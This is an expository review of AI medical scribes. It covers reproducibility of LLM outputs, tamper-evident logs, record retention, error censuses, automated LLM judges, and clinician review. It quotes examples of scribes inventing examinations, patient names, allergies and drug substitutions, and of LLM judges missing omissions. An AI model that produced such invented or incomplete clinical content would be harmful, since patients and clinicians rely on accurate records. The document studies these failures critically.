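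Repeating the run can show how often the fault occurs. If the investigator sends the same input 100 times and 30 drafts omit the request, the product has a serious weakness that probably affects other patients. If only one draft omits it, the fault is rare for this input. Either result is informative only if the new runs use the original model and settings, which can still produce different drafts each time.

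One reason is random sampling. The model gives each possible next token a score, z, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the output varies. Suppose the kidney draft has reached "ibuprofen stopped" and only two tokens could come next. One ends the draft and has a score of 2.0, and the other begins the request for a repeat test and has a score of 1.7. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 57 and 43 percent. At 0.2, the setting in the log, they are 82 and 18 percent, so about one draft in five would include the request. At zero, the software always picks the token with the higher score, so every draft would omit the request.

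A fixed seed, the starting number for the random-number generator, makes the software repeat the same random draws. But the model's token probabilities can still shift slightly between runs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such shifts can significantly affect the text when the temperature is above zero. If a draw falls close to the boundary between two tokens, a tiny shift can change which one the software picks.

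These shifts come from rounding. If a computer keeps four digits and adds 1000 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1001. A server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Batch size varies with the server's load, and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by the programmer Willison, considers this the main reason that hosted models give inconsistent output. The kidney draft could therefore depend on how many other doctors were using the service at 10:42.

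Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured this effect on a small model. They compared the model's top token at 32,640 positions in a set of texts, running each text first alone and then in a batch of 32. The top token changed at 62 positions (0.19 percent), and in every case the two leading scores were almost equal. When they ran the texts alone a second time, nothing changed.

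That is a low rate per token, but one different token can change everything after it. On maths problems, 53.8 percent of the answers in the baseline test differed somewhere between the two conditions. The effect also disappeared at certain text lengths, so identical output for one test document does not show that a vendor's product is reproducible.

Changing the software that runs the model can have a similar effect. Verma switched between two programs for the same part of the calculation and got different text for 39 to 55 percent of prompts, depending on the model. In repeated runs of one of the models with the same program, the text differed in less than 1 percent of cases.

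Different wording may still give the right answer. When Verma turned on a feature that reuses earlier calculations, the text changed for 34 to 47 percent of the maths problems. Average accuracy barely moved because 1.1 to 2.0 percent of the answers went from right to wrong and a similar share went from wrong to right. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy varied by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature zero. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task, and maths problems are a poor guide to how often a letter would leave out a follow-up test.

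The vendor can also change the product without telling the hospital. If the software calls a model by a general name such as "latest", that name may refer to a different model next month. Verma advises rejecting any log that identifies a model by a name whose meaning can change. Pinning, which means specifying one exact version, keeps the model the same. But the vendor can still change the prompt, the speech recognition or the server software, and it may have withdrawn the pinned model by the time a case reaches court.

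| Control | What it secures | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | The same random draws | Rounding can shift the probabilities |
| Temperature zero | No random draws | Rounding can reverse two nearly equal scores |
| Pinned model version | The same trained model | Other parts of the product can change, and the vendor can withdraw the version |
| Deterministic mode | The same result in any batch | Hardware or software can change |
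| 32-bit arithmetic | Much smaller rounding errors | Other parts of the product can change |

The last two controls require more computing resources. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 percent for the deterministic mode in SGLang, a program for running language models. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty saw no changed tokens with 32-bit arithmetic, but say it needs roughly twice the memory and computation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also found almost no variation with 32-bit arithmetic across 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size.

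A hospital using a hosted product usually cannot switch on either control itself. Storing the input and the raw draft is much cheaper, and it shows what the software wrote even if nobody can reproduce the draft.

### Making changes to the log detectable

A log is weak evidence if someone with an interest in the case can rewrite it. In the kidney case, a vendor could add the request for a repeat test to the raw draft in entry 5, making it look as if the doctor had deleted it. Chaining the entries with hashes makes such a change detectable.

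A hash function, H, turns any file into a short code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. In a chained log, the software calculates each hash from the new entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

If the vendor alters entry 5, the entry no longer matches its stored hash, h(5). The software calculated each later hash from the one before it, so h(6), h(7) and the rest no longer match either. An auditor can find the change by recalculating the chain from the start.

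A vendor that controls the whole log could recalculate the later hashes too, which takes a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the software has to send the latest hash regularly to someone the vendor does not control, such as the hospital or an independent time-stamping service. The vendor could then rewrite only the entries made since the software last sent a hash.

The chain protects entries after the software has written them. It cannot show that they were accurate, or that the software logged every event. If the doctor signed under a colleague's login, the log will preserve the wrong name.

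The chain still works when the hospital has to delete a sensitive file such as the audio recording, because entry 1 can contain the recording's hash instead of the recording itself. If a copy later turns up in a backup, its hash will show whether it matches the original. Someone could recover a short item, such as a creatinine value, from its hash by trying every plausible number, so the software should add a long string of random characters to short items before hashing them.

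### Provenance and audit events in FHIR

Hospitals and vendors can exchange much of this information through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a widely used standard for health data. Its Provenance resource describes where a piece of data came from, and its AuditEvent resource describes an action in a computer system, such as opening or changing a record.

The Provenance resource follows PROV, a general model for documenting the origin of data. *Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) applies PROV to the development of medical language models. An entity is a thing such as a dataset or document, an activity is a step that uses or produces it, and an agent is the person or software responsible. For the kidney letter, the Provenance resource would point to the signed text as its target. It would list the creatinine results, the medication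 entry, the transcript and the raw draft as entities, and the doctor and the drafting software as agents.

AuditEvents would record what users did. One would show that user 2207 opened the draft at 10:44:10, and another that the same user signed it 22 seconds later. If someone exported the transcript in May, a further AuditEvent would record the export.

The standard leaves two gaps. First, neither resource has a dedicated field for a prompt, a temperature or a seed, so the vendor has to define an extension or link to a separate file. Second, a link to a laboratory result may open the current version instead of the one the software used. If the laboratory later corrects 168 to 158, the investigator would find a number that the model never received. FHIR allows links to a specific version, but they work only if the record system keeps old versions.

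### How long to keep the recording, transcript and draft

The investigator can trace the request only because the kidney log still contains what the consultant said, as audio in entry 1 and as text in entries 2 to 4. In practice, the hospital would probably have deleted all of it by then. According to IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog summary of a *New England Journal of Medicine* article, most and perhaps all US institutions delete scribe transcripts once the note is final, and many never receive the audio from the vendor. This estimate comes from conversations among colleagues and in professional networks, because hospitals have not published their policies. Hospitals delete the transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice claims, and the transcripts are usually gone before a lawyer would file one.

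A few retention periods are public. Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* reports that UCLA Health keeps recordings for 14 days and that Microsoft says its scribe, Dragon Copilot, stores them for up to 90 days. The ward-round recording of 12 March would be deleted on 26 March under UCLA Health's limit and by 10 June under Microsoft's. Gerke and Simon, in a study cited by *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations*, found that practice differs considerably between vendors.

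Insurers see retained recordings mainly as a risk. ProAssurance's *Always On* warns doctors that a complete recording will "undoubtedly be discoverable", meaning that the other side in a lawsuit can demand it. Even a minor mismatch with the note could cast doubt on the whole record or suggest that the doctor had not reviewed the draft properly. MICA, another insurer, also lists data security and retention among the main areas of liability. But a recording can also protect a clinician. In the kidney case, it would prove that the consultant asked for the test, although it would count against the doctor who signed the letter.

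Lawyers who advise hospitals tend to recommend storing different kinds of material separately. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah would keep clinician-reviewed text in the medical record, drafts under a retention policy, and system logs in separate technical files. Flynn cautions that keeping too much also creates risk in litigation. Separating the material keeps the note readable, but a court may still order a hospital to hand over relevant files from outside the medical record.

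Automatic deletion also has to stop when a lawsuit is likely. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026) advises hospitals to make sure a vendor's deletion terms fit their procedures for preserving evidence. Otherwise, the vendor's server could delete a patient's audio, for example on day 14, even after the hospital has told its staff to keep everything about that patient.

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says that the recording and transcript "could be deleted" once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy (reported in March in HTN's *Ambient scribe technology guidance for healthcare and information governance professionals launches*, 2026). It suggests that clinicians tell patients at the start that the recording will be deleted once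 the clinician has checked the notes. Patients' right to a copy of their data covers the recording and transcript, and the organisation should pause deletion once a patient has made a request.

American patients have a weaker claim to recordings and transcripts. *All About AI Scribes*, by the law firm McDermott, says these may be among the records patients can obtain under HIPAA, depending on how the provider uses them.

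A judge in Washington State reached a narrower result under state law on 7 August, in *Raphael v. Mantei*. Henry's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* reports that a patient had asked for the recording of a telehealth visit in which her doctor withdrew from her care. The court found that the state's medical records law exempted the recording from disclosure because the clinic used it for an "administrative purpose", to help write the note. Henry writes for the American Medical Association, which had filed a brief supporting this view. Other courts need not follow the decision, because it comes from a trial court. It also concerned a patient's right of access, not what a court can order a clinic to produce in a malpractice case.

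There are also medical reasons to keep more. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* proposes using the transcripts for clinical audit, because they contain reasoning that a clinician said aloud but that coded data and written notes may lack. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* argues that deletion can erase patients' own accounts of their illness, but acknowledges that a store of identifiable recordings is a target for hackers and conflicts with the legal principle of holding no more personal data than necessary.

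The raw draft is the easiest record to justify keeping. It usually contains little sensitive information beyond what is in the signed note, and comparing the two shows what the doctor changed. In the kidney case, the draft would prove that the doctor did not delete the request, but not that the consultant had made one. A hospital could also keep the transcripts of a random sample of consultations, which NHS England's exception for monitoring appears to allow. The sample would help the hospital measure how often the product omits follow-up tests, but it would probably not include the patient in the kidney case.

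An individual patient's recording is kept only if someone notices a problem before the deletion date. The repeat test was due by 19 March, so with a 14-day limit the hospital would have had one week to discover that nobody had done it and stop the deletion.

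## Measuring errors in generated reports

A hospital that keeps transcripts of some consultations can compare them with the notes and count the errors. The error rate depends on the scribe, on what reviewers count as an error, and on what they divide the total by. In *One note in three*, an August 2026 census of three commercial scribes, Fox and colleagues measured how much their counting method affected the result.

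### How the census worked

The three scribes wrote up the same 142 consultations. Fifty-seven were recordings of British clinicians with actors as patients, and 45 were simulated American outpatient visits. The researchers wrote the other 40, and in 30 of them planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C worked from audio, while Scribe A worked from text transcripts and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats. Together, the scribes produced 565 notes.

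Language models did most of the reading. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven of those passes each looked for one particular kind of error, and the other looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and a model from another company, GPT-5.5, then compared each of the 5,898 with the full note and transcript. The researchers told both models to reject a candidate if they had any defensible reason to, and a third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 candidates remained, about one in ten.

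At least one surviving error appeared in 177 of the 565 notes, or 31.3 percent (95 percent confidence interval 27.0 to 35.6). The share was 21 percent for Scribe A, 40 percent for Scribe B and 42 percent for Scribe C. Fox and colleagues decline to rank the products, partly because Scribe A did not have to recognise speech. They also warn that the 618 findings overcount separate errors, since a mistake found in two of the twelve readings counts twice. Their lowest estimate is about 265 separate errors.

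Two clinicians checked samples of the findings without knowing which candidates the models had accepted. Fox, a physician, read 21 accepted findings mixed with nine rejected candidates, and upheld 20 of the 21. A clinician with no other part in the study upheld all 12 accepted findings in a separate sample. Between them, they also saw 13 rejected candidates and judged all of them to be real errors. The models had rated these 13 important but rejected them anyway, so the models were probably stricter than a clinician would be. But the two clinicians dismissed only one of the 46 items they saw, and people who are asked to check a list of alleged errors may tend to agree with it.

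Fox and colleagues carried out the study at Composo, Fox's employer, which builds tools for evaluating AI. They used none of its commercial products and released their prompts and findings, but such a company benefits when hospitals worry about how to measure errors.

### What the scribes got wrong

The table shows the five largest groups of findings and one small group that Fox and colleagues could not fit into any published category.

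| Kind of error | Findings | Separate errors (approx.) | Consultations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies and medication | 111 | 47 | 33 | The clinician allows up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gives half that dose |
| Invented name or sex | 93 | 49 | 34 | The patient's name is inaudible, and the note supplies "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug |
| Diagnosis left out | 53 | 32 | 22 | The note gives the advice for gastroenteritis but not the diagnosis |
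| Invented calendar date | 44 | 20 | 17 | Pain that "started yesterday" acquires a specific date |
| Invented physical examination | 42 | 13 | 10 | The note of a telephone call reports examination findings |
| Retracted treatment recorded as given | 11 | 2 | 1 | The note records a thumb splint that the clinician had decided against |

Some of the medication errors would be dangerous. One note replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug nobody had mentioned. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack.

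The invented examinations came from Scribes B and C. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but could not. Scribe C's note nevertheless has a physical-examination section that describes the patient's rash.

In the retracted treatment case, the clinician proposed a thumb spica, a type of splint, and immediately changed the plan: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Scribe A recorded "Thumb spica applied". The clinician did mention the splint, so the error is not pure invention, and a link from the note to the transcript would lead to that mention. All 11 findings come from one consultation, so they show that the error can happen but not how often.

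Models grading the findings against a written rubric rated 476 of 617 as critical, meaning the error could plausibly change what a clinician does. The share is high partly because earlier steps had removed most minor errors. Nine of the eleven broad families of error appeared in at least two products' notes of the same consultation. However, the missing diagnoses in the table all came from Scribe A and probably reflect the format of its notes.

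### Limits of the census

The researchers gave the scribes no patient records, whereas a scribe connected to a hospital's record system would usually have the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. If invented identities and dates are not counted as errors, the share of notes with an error falls from 31.3 to 24.8 percent. Scribe C's share falls by 12 percentage points and Scribe A's by only 3, so a different product has the highest share, although the gap is too small to be sure that it is the worst. Records can also introduce errors, such as an outdated medication list, so 24.8 percent is not an estimate for a connected scribe.

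Fox and colleagues could not tell which software versions they had tested, because none of the three products gave a version number. They collected most of the notes between 9 and 11 August 2026 and the other 121 in June. They also withheld the products' names and the full text of the notes, citing the vendors' terms of service. A buyer therefore cannot look up a scribe in the census, or know whether the version on sale today would make the same errors.

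The overall rate also depends on the mix of consultations. The rate was 43 percent for notes from the British recordings and 14 percent for notes from ten scripts whose author did not know about the planted details when writing them. All the consultations were in English, and none took place on a hospital ward. The models reviewed the candidates only once, so nobody knows how much the count would change on a second run.

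### How the review standard changes the rate

Fox and colleagues then had Claude Opus 5 review 115 of the notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, again under a more lenient instruction. It told the model to accept a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable. The model, its settings and the evidence stayed the same. The researchers had also stored each model's original verdicts, so they could compare four standards.

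| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates accepted | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of accepted candidates from 9.3 to 79.0 percent. The lenient review accepted all 134 candidates that had survived the full strict process, and 889 more. The choice of model also mattered. GPT-5.5 alone found errors in twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 under the same strict instruction. "One note in three" is therefore accurate only for a particular reviewer and instruction. There is no independent answer key to establish which of the four rates is right.

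A strict standard also filters out some kinds of error more than others. In the full census, the models accepted 32 percent of candidate dose or measurement errors, which a reviewer can check by comparing two numbers. They accepted only 6 percent of candidate omissions, because a reviewer can often argue that the missing fact was not needed.

They could also reject an omission because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, which was the reason for 10 of the 40 rejections the researchers examined. Suppose the kidney letter had said "monitor kidney function" in a paragraph of general advice. A strict reviewer might decide that this covered the consultant's request, even though the family doctor would still not know that a blood test was due within a week.

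Two vendors' research teams have found similar effects in their own products, according to Fox and colleagues. The share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2 to 9.1 percent when Vachhani and colleagues (2026) counted clinically reasonable inferences as supported. In Bergman and colleagues (2026), an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of AI notes, while clinicians reviewing the notes unaided found errors in 6.2 percent.

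### Why omissions dominate some studies

Omissions made up 23 percent of the errors in the census, but more than half in the earlier audits by Biro and colleagues (2025), Anderson and colleagues (2025) and Kernberg and colleagues (2024). Taylor and colleagues (2026) instead had physicians assess AI drafts of their own clinic notes and reported the share of notes with an accidental omission. The table follows Fox and colleagues' account of these studies.

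| Study | What the researchers tested | Who identified the errors | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Two scribes, with residents reading scripted encounters aloud | The residents, with two reviewers sorting the errors | 83% and 54% of errors |
| Anderson and colleagues | Five scribes, 14 simulated encounters | Graders with a rubric for each case | 76% of errors |
| Kernberg and colleagues | ChatGPT-4, working from transcripts | Two clinical experts with a list of required elements | 86% of errors |
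| Taylor and colleagues | 356 notes from a real clinic pilot | The physicians who had seen the patients | In 18% of notes |
| Fox and colleagues | Three scribes, 142 consultations | Language models told to reject doubtful candidates | 23% of errors, in 15% of notes |

Claude Opus 5 proposed 1,284 candidate omissions in the census, more candidates than in any other targeted search, but the strict review removed almost all of them. The low share of omissions that remained therefore does not show that the three scribes omitted less. If omissions had survived review as often as invented content did, they would have been the largest class. Experts who start from a list of required elements, as Kernberg and colleagues' reviewers did, will find more omissions. Two studies that measured the share of notes with an omission had similar results, 18 and 15 percent, though this may be partly luck because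 the studies differed in almost every other way.

### From a rate per sentence to a rate per note

The lowest error rates in this field are calculated per sentence. Asgari and colleagues had 50 doctors label 12,999 sentences in notes written by language models. The doctors found hallucinations in 1.47 percent of the note sentences and found that the notes omitted 3.45 percent of the transcript sentences. Fox and colleagues note that this study, too, has ties to a vendor.

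A clinician signs whole notes, so the rate per note is more useful. If a note has 40 sentences and each has a 1.47 percent chance of being a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hallucination is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)^40 ≈ 0.45

A rate that seems negligible could mean that 45 percent of notes contain a hallucination, which is higher than the headline rate in the census.

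In reality the errors are not independent. A scribe that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat the error in the history, the medication list and the plan. A few seconds of bad audio can spoil several neighbouring sentences, and a template with a physical-examination section may lead a scribe to generate a whole set of made-up findings for one telephone call. The average is still 40 × 0.0147, or about 0.59 hallucinated sentences per note, but those sentences are concentrated in fewer notes. If they always came in groups of three, only about 18 percent of notes would contain any, compared with 59 percent if no note had more than one.

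The census data show some of this clustering. Even on the lowest estimate, there were 265 separate errors in 565 notes. If they had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 37 percent of the notes, but only 31.3 percent were affected. A supplier that has labelled every sentence can count the affected notes, so a buyer should ask for that number instead of calculating it.

The two rates from Asgari and colleagues also have different denominators. The 1.47 percent hallucination rate is a share of the sentences in the note, while the 3.45 percent omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcript. If a 40-sentence note comes from a 150-sentence transcript, these rates correspond to about 0.59 hallucinated sentences and 5.2 omitted ones. Omissions would then outnumber hallucinations almost nine to one, although the omission rate is little more than twice the hallucination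 rate.

### Comparing scribes with clinicians

None of these rates shows whether a scribe's notes are worse than the ones clinicians would have written. The census had no clinicians' notes for comparison. Palm and colleagues (2025) compared AI and physician notes for the same encounters and reported hallucinations in 31 percent of the AI notes and 20 percent of the physicians' notes. All the authors had relationships with the vendor whose scribe they tested, and the reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question about hallucinations in each note. The physicians' rate is surprisingly high, perhaps because reviewers mistook what physicians already knew about a patient for inventions.

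Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard primary-care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. But they used a version of a rating scale that had been unreliable in an earlier study of emergency-department notes, where two raters' scores for the same note were almost unrelated.

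Clinicians' notes also do poorly against a demanding standard. In their companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes that researchers use as model answers when testing scribes. Every note differed from its transcript in at least one way that mattered, with an average of about 11 such discrepancies per note in the British set and 7 in the American set. A test that scores a scribe by its similarity to these notes will penalise it for including facts that the clinician left out.

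### Automated judges and missing facts

Checking notes against transcripts takes time, so vendors and hospitals increasingly use an LLM judge, a second language model that compares the two and flags problems. The companion paper tests whether these judges detect omissions. Fox and colleagues had models list the facts in each transcript and correct the note to match. They then paired corrected notes with faulty versions, which either had one fact deleted or contained an added or altered statement.

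A judge that guessed would rate the faulty version below the correct version half the time, which gives a score of 0.5. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered statements, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The judges did no better when they assessed one note at a time, as they would in a hospital. The two designs that caught the most omissions flagged 40 to 42 percent of the notes with an omission, but also 32 percent of the correct notes.

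Changing the task helped more than rewording the instructions, asking the judge eight times or having software optimise the prompt, none of which produced a usable detector. One model now lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a judge then checks the note for each fact separately. For the kidney letter, the question "is anything missing?" becomes "does the letter request a repeat creatinine test within a week?"

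How the software combines the answers also matters. Correct notes contained 95.3 percent of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9 percent, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the percentage. Fox and colleagues therefore flagged a note if any critical fact was missing. This caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the correct ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure, given to a model allowed to reason at greater length, caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. The single prompt cost about a tenth as much per note when each consultation had only one note, but it produced only a score, while the first method also identified the missing fact.

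Both methods still miss most omissions, and they almost always fail when the note repeats the deleted fact under another heading. The test may also be circular, because the researchers built it by listing facts and then found that listing facts works best. A simple checker with different prompts did about as well at telling the two versions apart, which eases this concern somewhat. Fox also reviewed ten notes on which the new method and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which. Fox sided with the new method every time, which is encouraging, although Fox also designed the study.

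The results also depend on which notes are judged. The long prompt flags any note that scores below 10 out of 10, and more than 90 percent of the correct test notes scored 10. Only 55.8 percent of the real scribe notes in which the census had found no error scored 10, so the same rule would have flagged the other 44 percent. A hospital that buys an automated judge has to reset the threshold using its own notes, and a low number of flags is not evidence that a scribe omits little.

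### Errors that patients found

Patients sometimes notice errors that no one was measuring. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports several cases from an August warning by Healthwatch England, the statutory watchdog for patients. One patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was told they had the condition. Another scribe replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. A third left out a consultant's instruction that the patient seek a repeat prescription for migraine medication. A scribe also wrongly recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

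These cases resemble the errors in the census, but they cannot be used to estimate an error rate. Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on 44 stories from people who chose to send them in. One of them, a health professional, recognised a misdiagnosis in their own summary, which staff described as a typo. A patient without that training might have believed it, and patients who never read their records would not notice errors to report. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether AI scribes' summaries contain more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' notes.

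The problem has occurred before, and in tools other than scribes. In 2025 Fortune reported on an NHS patient whose AI-generated summary contained invented symptoms, a false diagnosis of diabetes and a fictitious hospital. The practice apparently did not correct the errors before they entered the patient's record.

### What to ask about a quoted error rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and might have misled hospitals. In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces paid no fine and denied wrongdoing, but agreed to define any accuracy measure it advertised and explain how it had calculated the number.

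A rate that low is very hard to demonstrate. If a tester checks n items and finds no errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 items and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes per item, that would take 25,000 hours.

Buyers do not always give accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) criticises how the province approved 20 scribe vendors for its doctors. During the bidding, evaluators had noticed inaccuracies in the notes of most of them. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), nine scribes invented steps in the treatment plan, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed.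 Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026) adds that 17 missed key details. The accuracy of the notes counted for only 4 percent of the points in the bidding, compared with 30 percent for a presence in Ontario. The evaluators used just two simulated conversations, so a scribe that made no mistakes in them might still make mistakes in others.

In England, NHS England requires organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, as Fox and colleagues note, but there is no standard method for calculating one. A buyer therefore needs answers to several questions before the number means anything:

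- Is it a share of sentences, of notes or of all the errors found?
- Who decided what was an error, and what exact instructions did they have?
- Did they search the transcript for omissions, or check only the statements in the note?
- Did they leave out minor errors? Oleson's vendor-written *DeepScore* (2024) gives a rate of 90.2 percent for information captured, which treats missing information as a defect only if it is major or critical.
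- Which version of the product did they test, and did it have access to patient records?
- How did clinicians' own notes score under the same rules?

A hospital can also run its own test using Fox and colleagues' method, which anyone can reuse. The language models that reviewed all 565 notes cost them about $530. Testing real consultations this way would send complete transcripts to two AI companies, so the hospital would need data-protection agreements first. It would also need a large enough sample. In the sample of 115 notes, the rate was 27.8 percent, but the confidence interval of 20.5 to 36.6 percent was too wide to distinguish two products ten percentage points apart.

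## Checking a draft before signing it

Most rules rely on the signing clinician to find errors, whatever the product's error rate. In all its examples of scribes that are not medical devices, the MHRA assumes that a clinician reviews the text, and California waives its AI disclaimer for messages that a provider has read and reviewed. Vendors also rely on this check. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical director at the scribe company Heidi, calls clinician review "a critical safety control" in *Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored feature in Healthcare Today. He adds that almost nobody has been trained in it.

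### What the check has to do

A clinician who reads a draft only to see whether it makes sense will catch garbled sentences but few hallucinations, because hallucinations usually make sense. The clinician has to compare each statement with the source data or their memory of the consultation, and look for facts that the draft leaves out. It probably helps to recall the important facts before reading the draft, because a fluent summary can make its selection of facts seem like the obvious one.

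In the invented kidney case, the resident doctor signed 22 seconds after opening the draft. That was enough time to read seven words and perhaps look up two creatinine values, but not to go through the transcript of a ward round that lasted nearly seven minutes. If the resident had missed the round, only the transcript would have shown the consultant's request. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note.

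### Writing less and checking more

Software that drafts a report does much of the writing, but the clinician still has to check the result. Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026), in *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, studied this shift in 64 Reddit discussions, mostly from nursing and medical forums. In the few threads about AI documentation, contributors described faster drafting, but they still had to check the text against its sources. Some also had to reconstruct clinical reasoning that the draft had left out. The researchers suggest that employers may give clinicians more work because they expect AI to save time, even though the drafts still need checking.

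Their test case is the discharge of a newborn from intensive care. Deciding whether the baby is ready to go home requires the medical record, what nurses have seen at the bedside and what the parents have learned to do. Yet responsibility for the discharge can fall on one person. If software drafted the discharge document, that person would have to verify statements about things they had not seen.

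Atiku and colleagues use the term "oversight asymmetry" for cases where a reviewer has to check an output but lacks the information, time or authority to do it properly. The resident in the kidney case would be an example if they had missed the ward round and had no time to read the transcript. The researchers did not observe any AI-assisted neonatal discharges, and Reddit comments cannot show how common the problem is. But a hospital can use the definition to check whether each person it asks to sign drafts has the information, time and authority to review them.

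A small pilot also found that drafts needing few changes do not necessarily save time. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports and changed only about 8 percent of the content. Because they were responsible for the reports, they still had to verify all of the text, so they did not report significant time savings.

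### How much clinicians say they check

The most direct figures come from *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues, 28 October 2026), a survey at the largest hospital in western Romania and its affiliated university. It received usable answers from 126 physicians, residents, nurses and public health specialists. Of these, 56 used generative AI for documentation at least once a week, and 50 of the 56 used ChatGPT. Their most common tasks were referral or discharge letters and discharge summaries.

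These regular users said they checked an average of 70 percent of outputs line by line before adding them to the record. Thirty-six of them (64 percent) had encountered at least one clinically relevant error, defined in the questionnaire as one that could have affected a patient's diagnosis, treatment, follow-up or safety if left uncorrected.

Users who trusted the output more tended to verify less of it, but the relationship was modest (rank correlation −0.31). Average trust was only 44 on a scale of 0 to 100, so clinicians can leave drafts unchecked without trusting them much. Time pressure is a plausible reason, and only about one respondent in five knew of any institutional guidance on these tools.

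Respondents who had encountered an error said they verified 74 percent of outputs, compared with 64 percent among those who had not. Finding an error may have made them more careful, but people who check more will also find more errors.

These figures are the users' own estimates, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. The survey also cannot show what happened to the other 30 percent of outputs. Some users may have skimmed routine letters to focus on riskier ones, while others may have pasted the text straight into the record. Users might also develop different habits with a hospital's own scribe than with a consumer chatbot.

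Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, recorded how nine eye surgeons in India answered patients' questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. When the surgeons could edit the draft directly, they changed only 34 of 144 answers (24 percent). In a mild form of automation bias, one surgeon left in the advice to wait one week before washing the head, despite normally recommending two, because the draft was "not completely wrong".

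But leaving a draft alone was often a good decision. Other doctors, who did not know how each answer had been produced, rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than the answers written from scratch. They rated edited drafts as harmful seven times and answers written from scratch 14 times. The researchers had not planted any errors, so the study cannot show what share of serious mistakes the surgeons would have caught.

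### What happens when the software is wrong

Planted errors give a clearer test because the researchers know where the mistakes are. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to BI-RADS categories with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

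Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggested category was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent. Some of the wrong ratings would probably have been wrong without any suggestion. Choosing a category is also a matter of judgement, whereas someone checking a draft can often compare a statement with a recorded fact.

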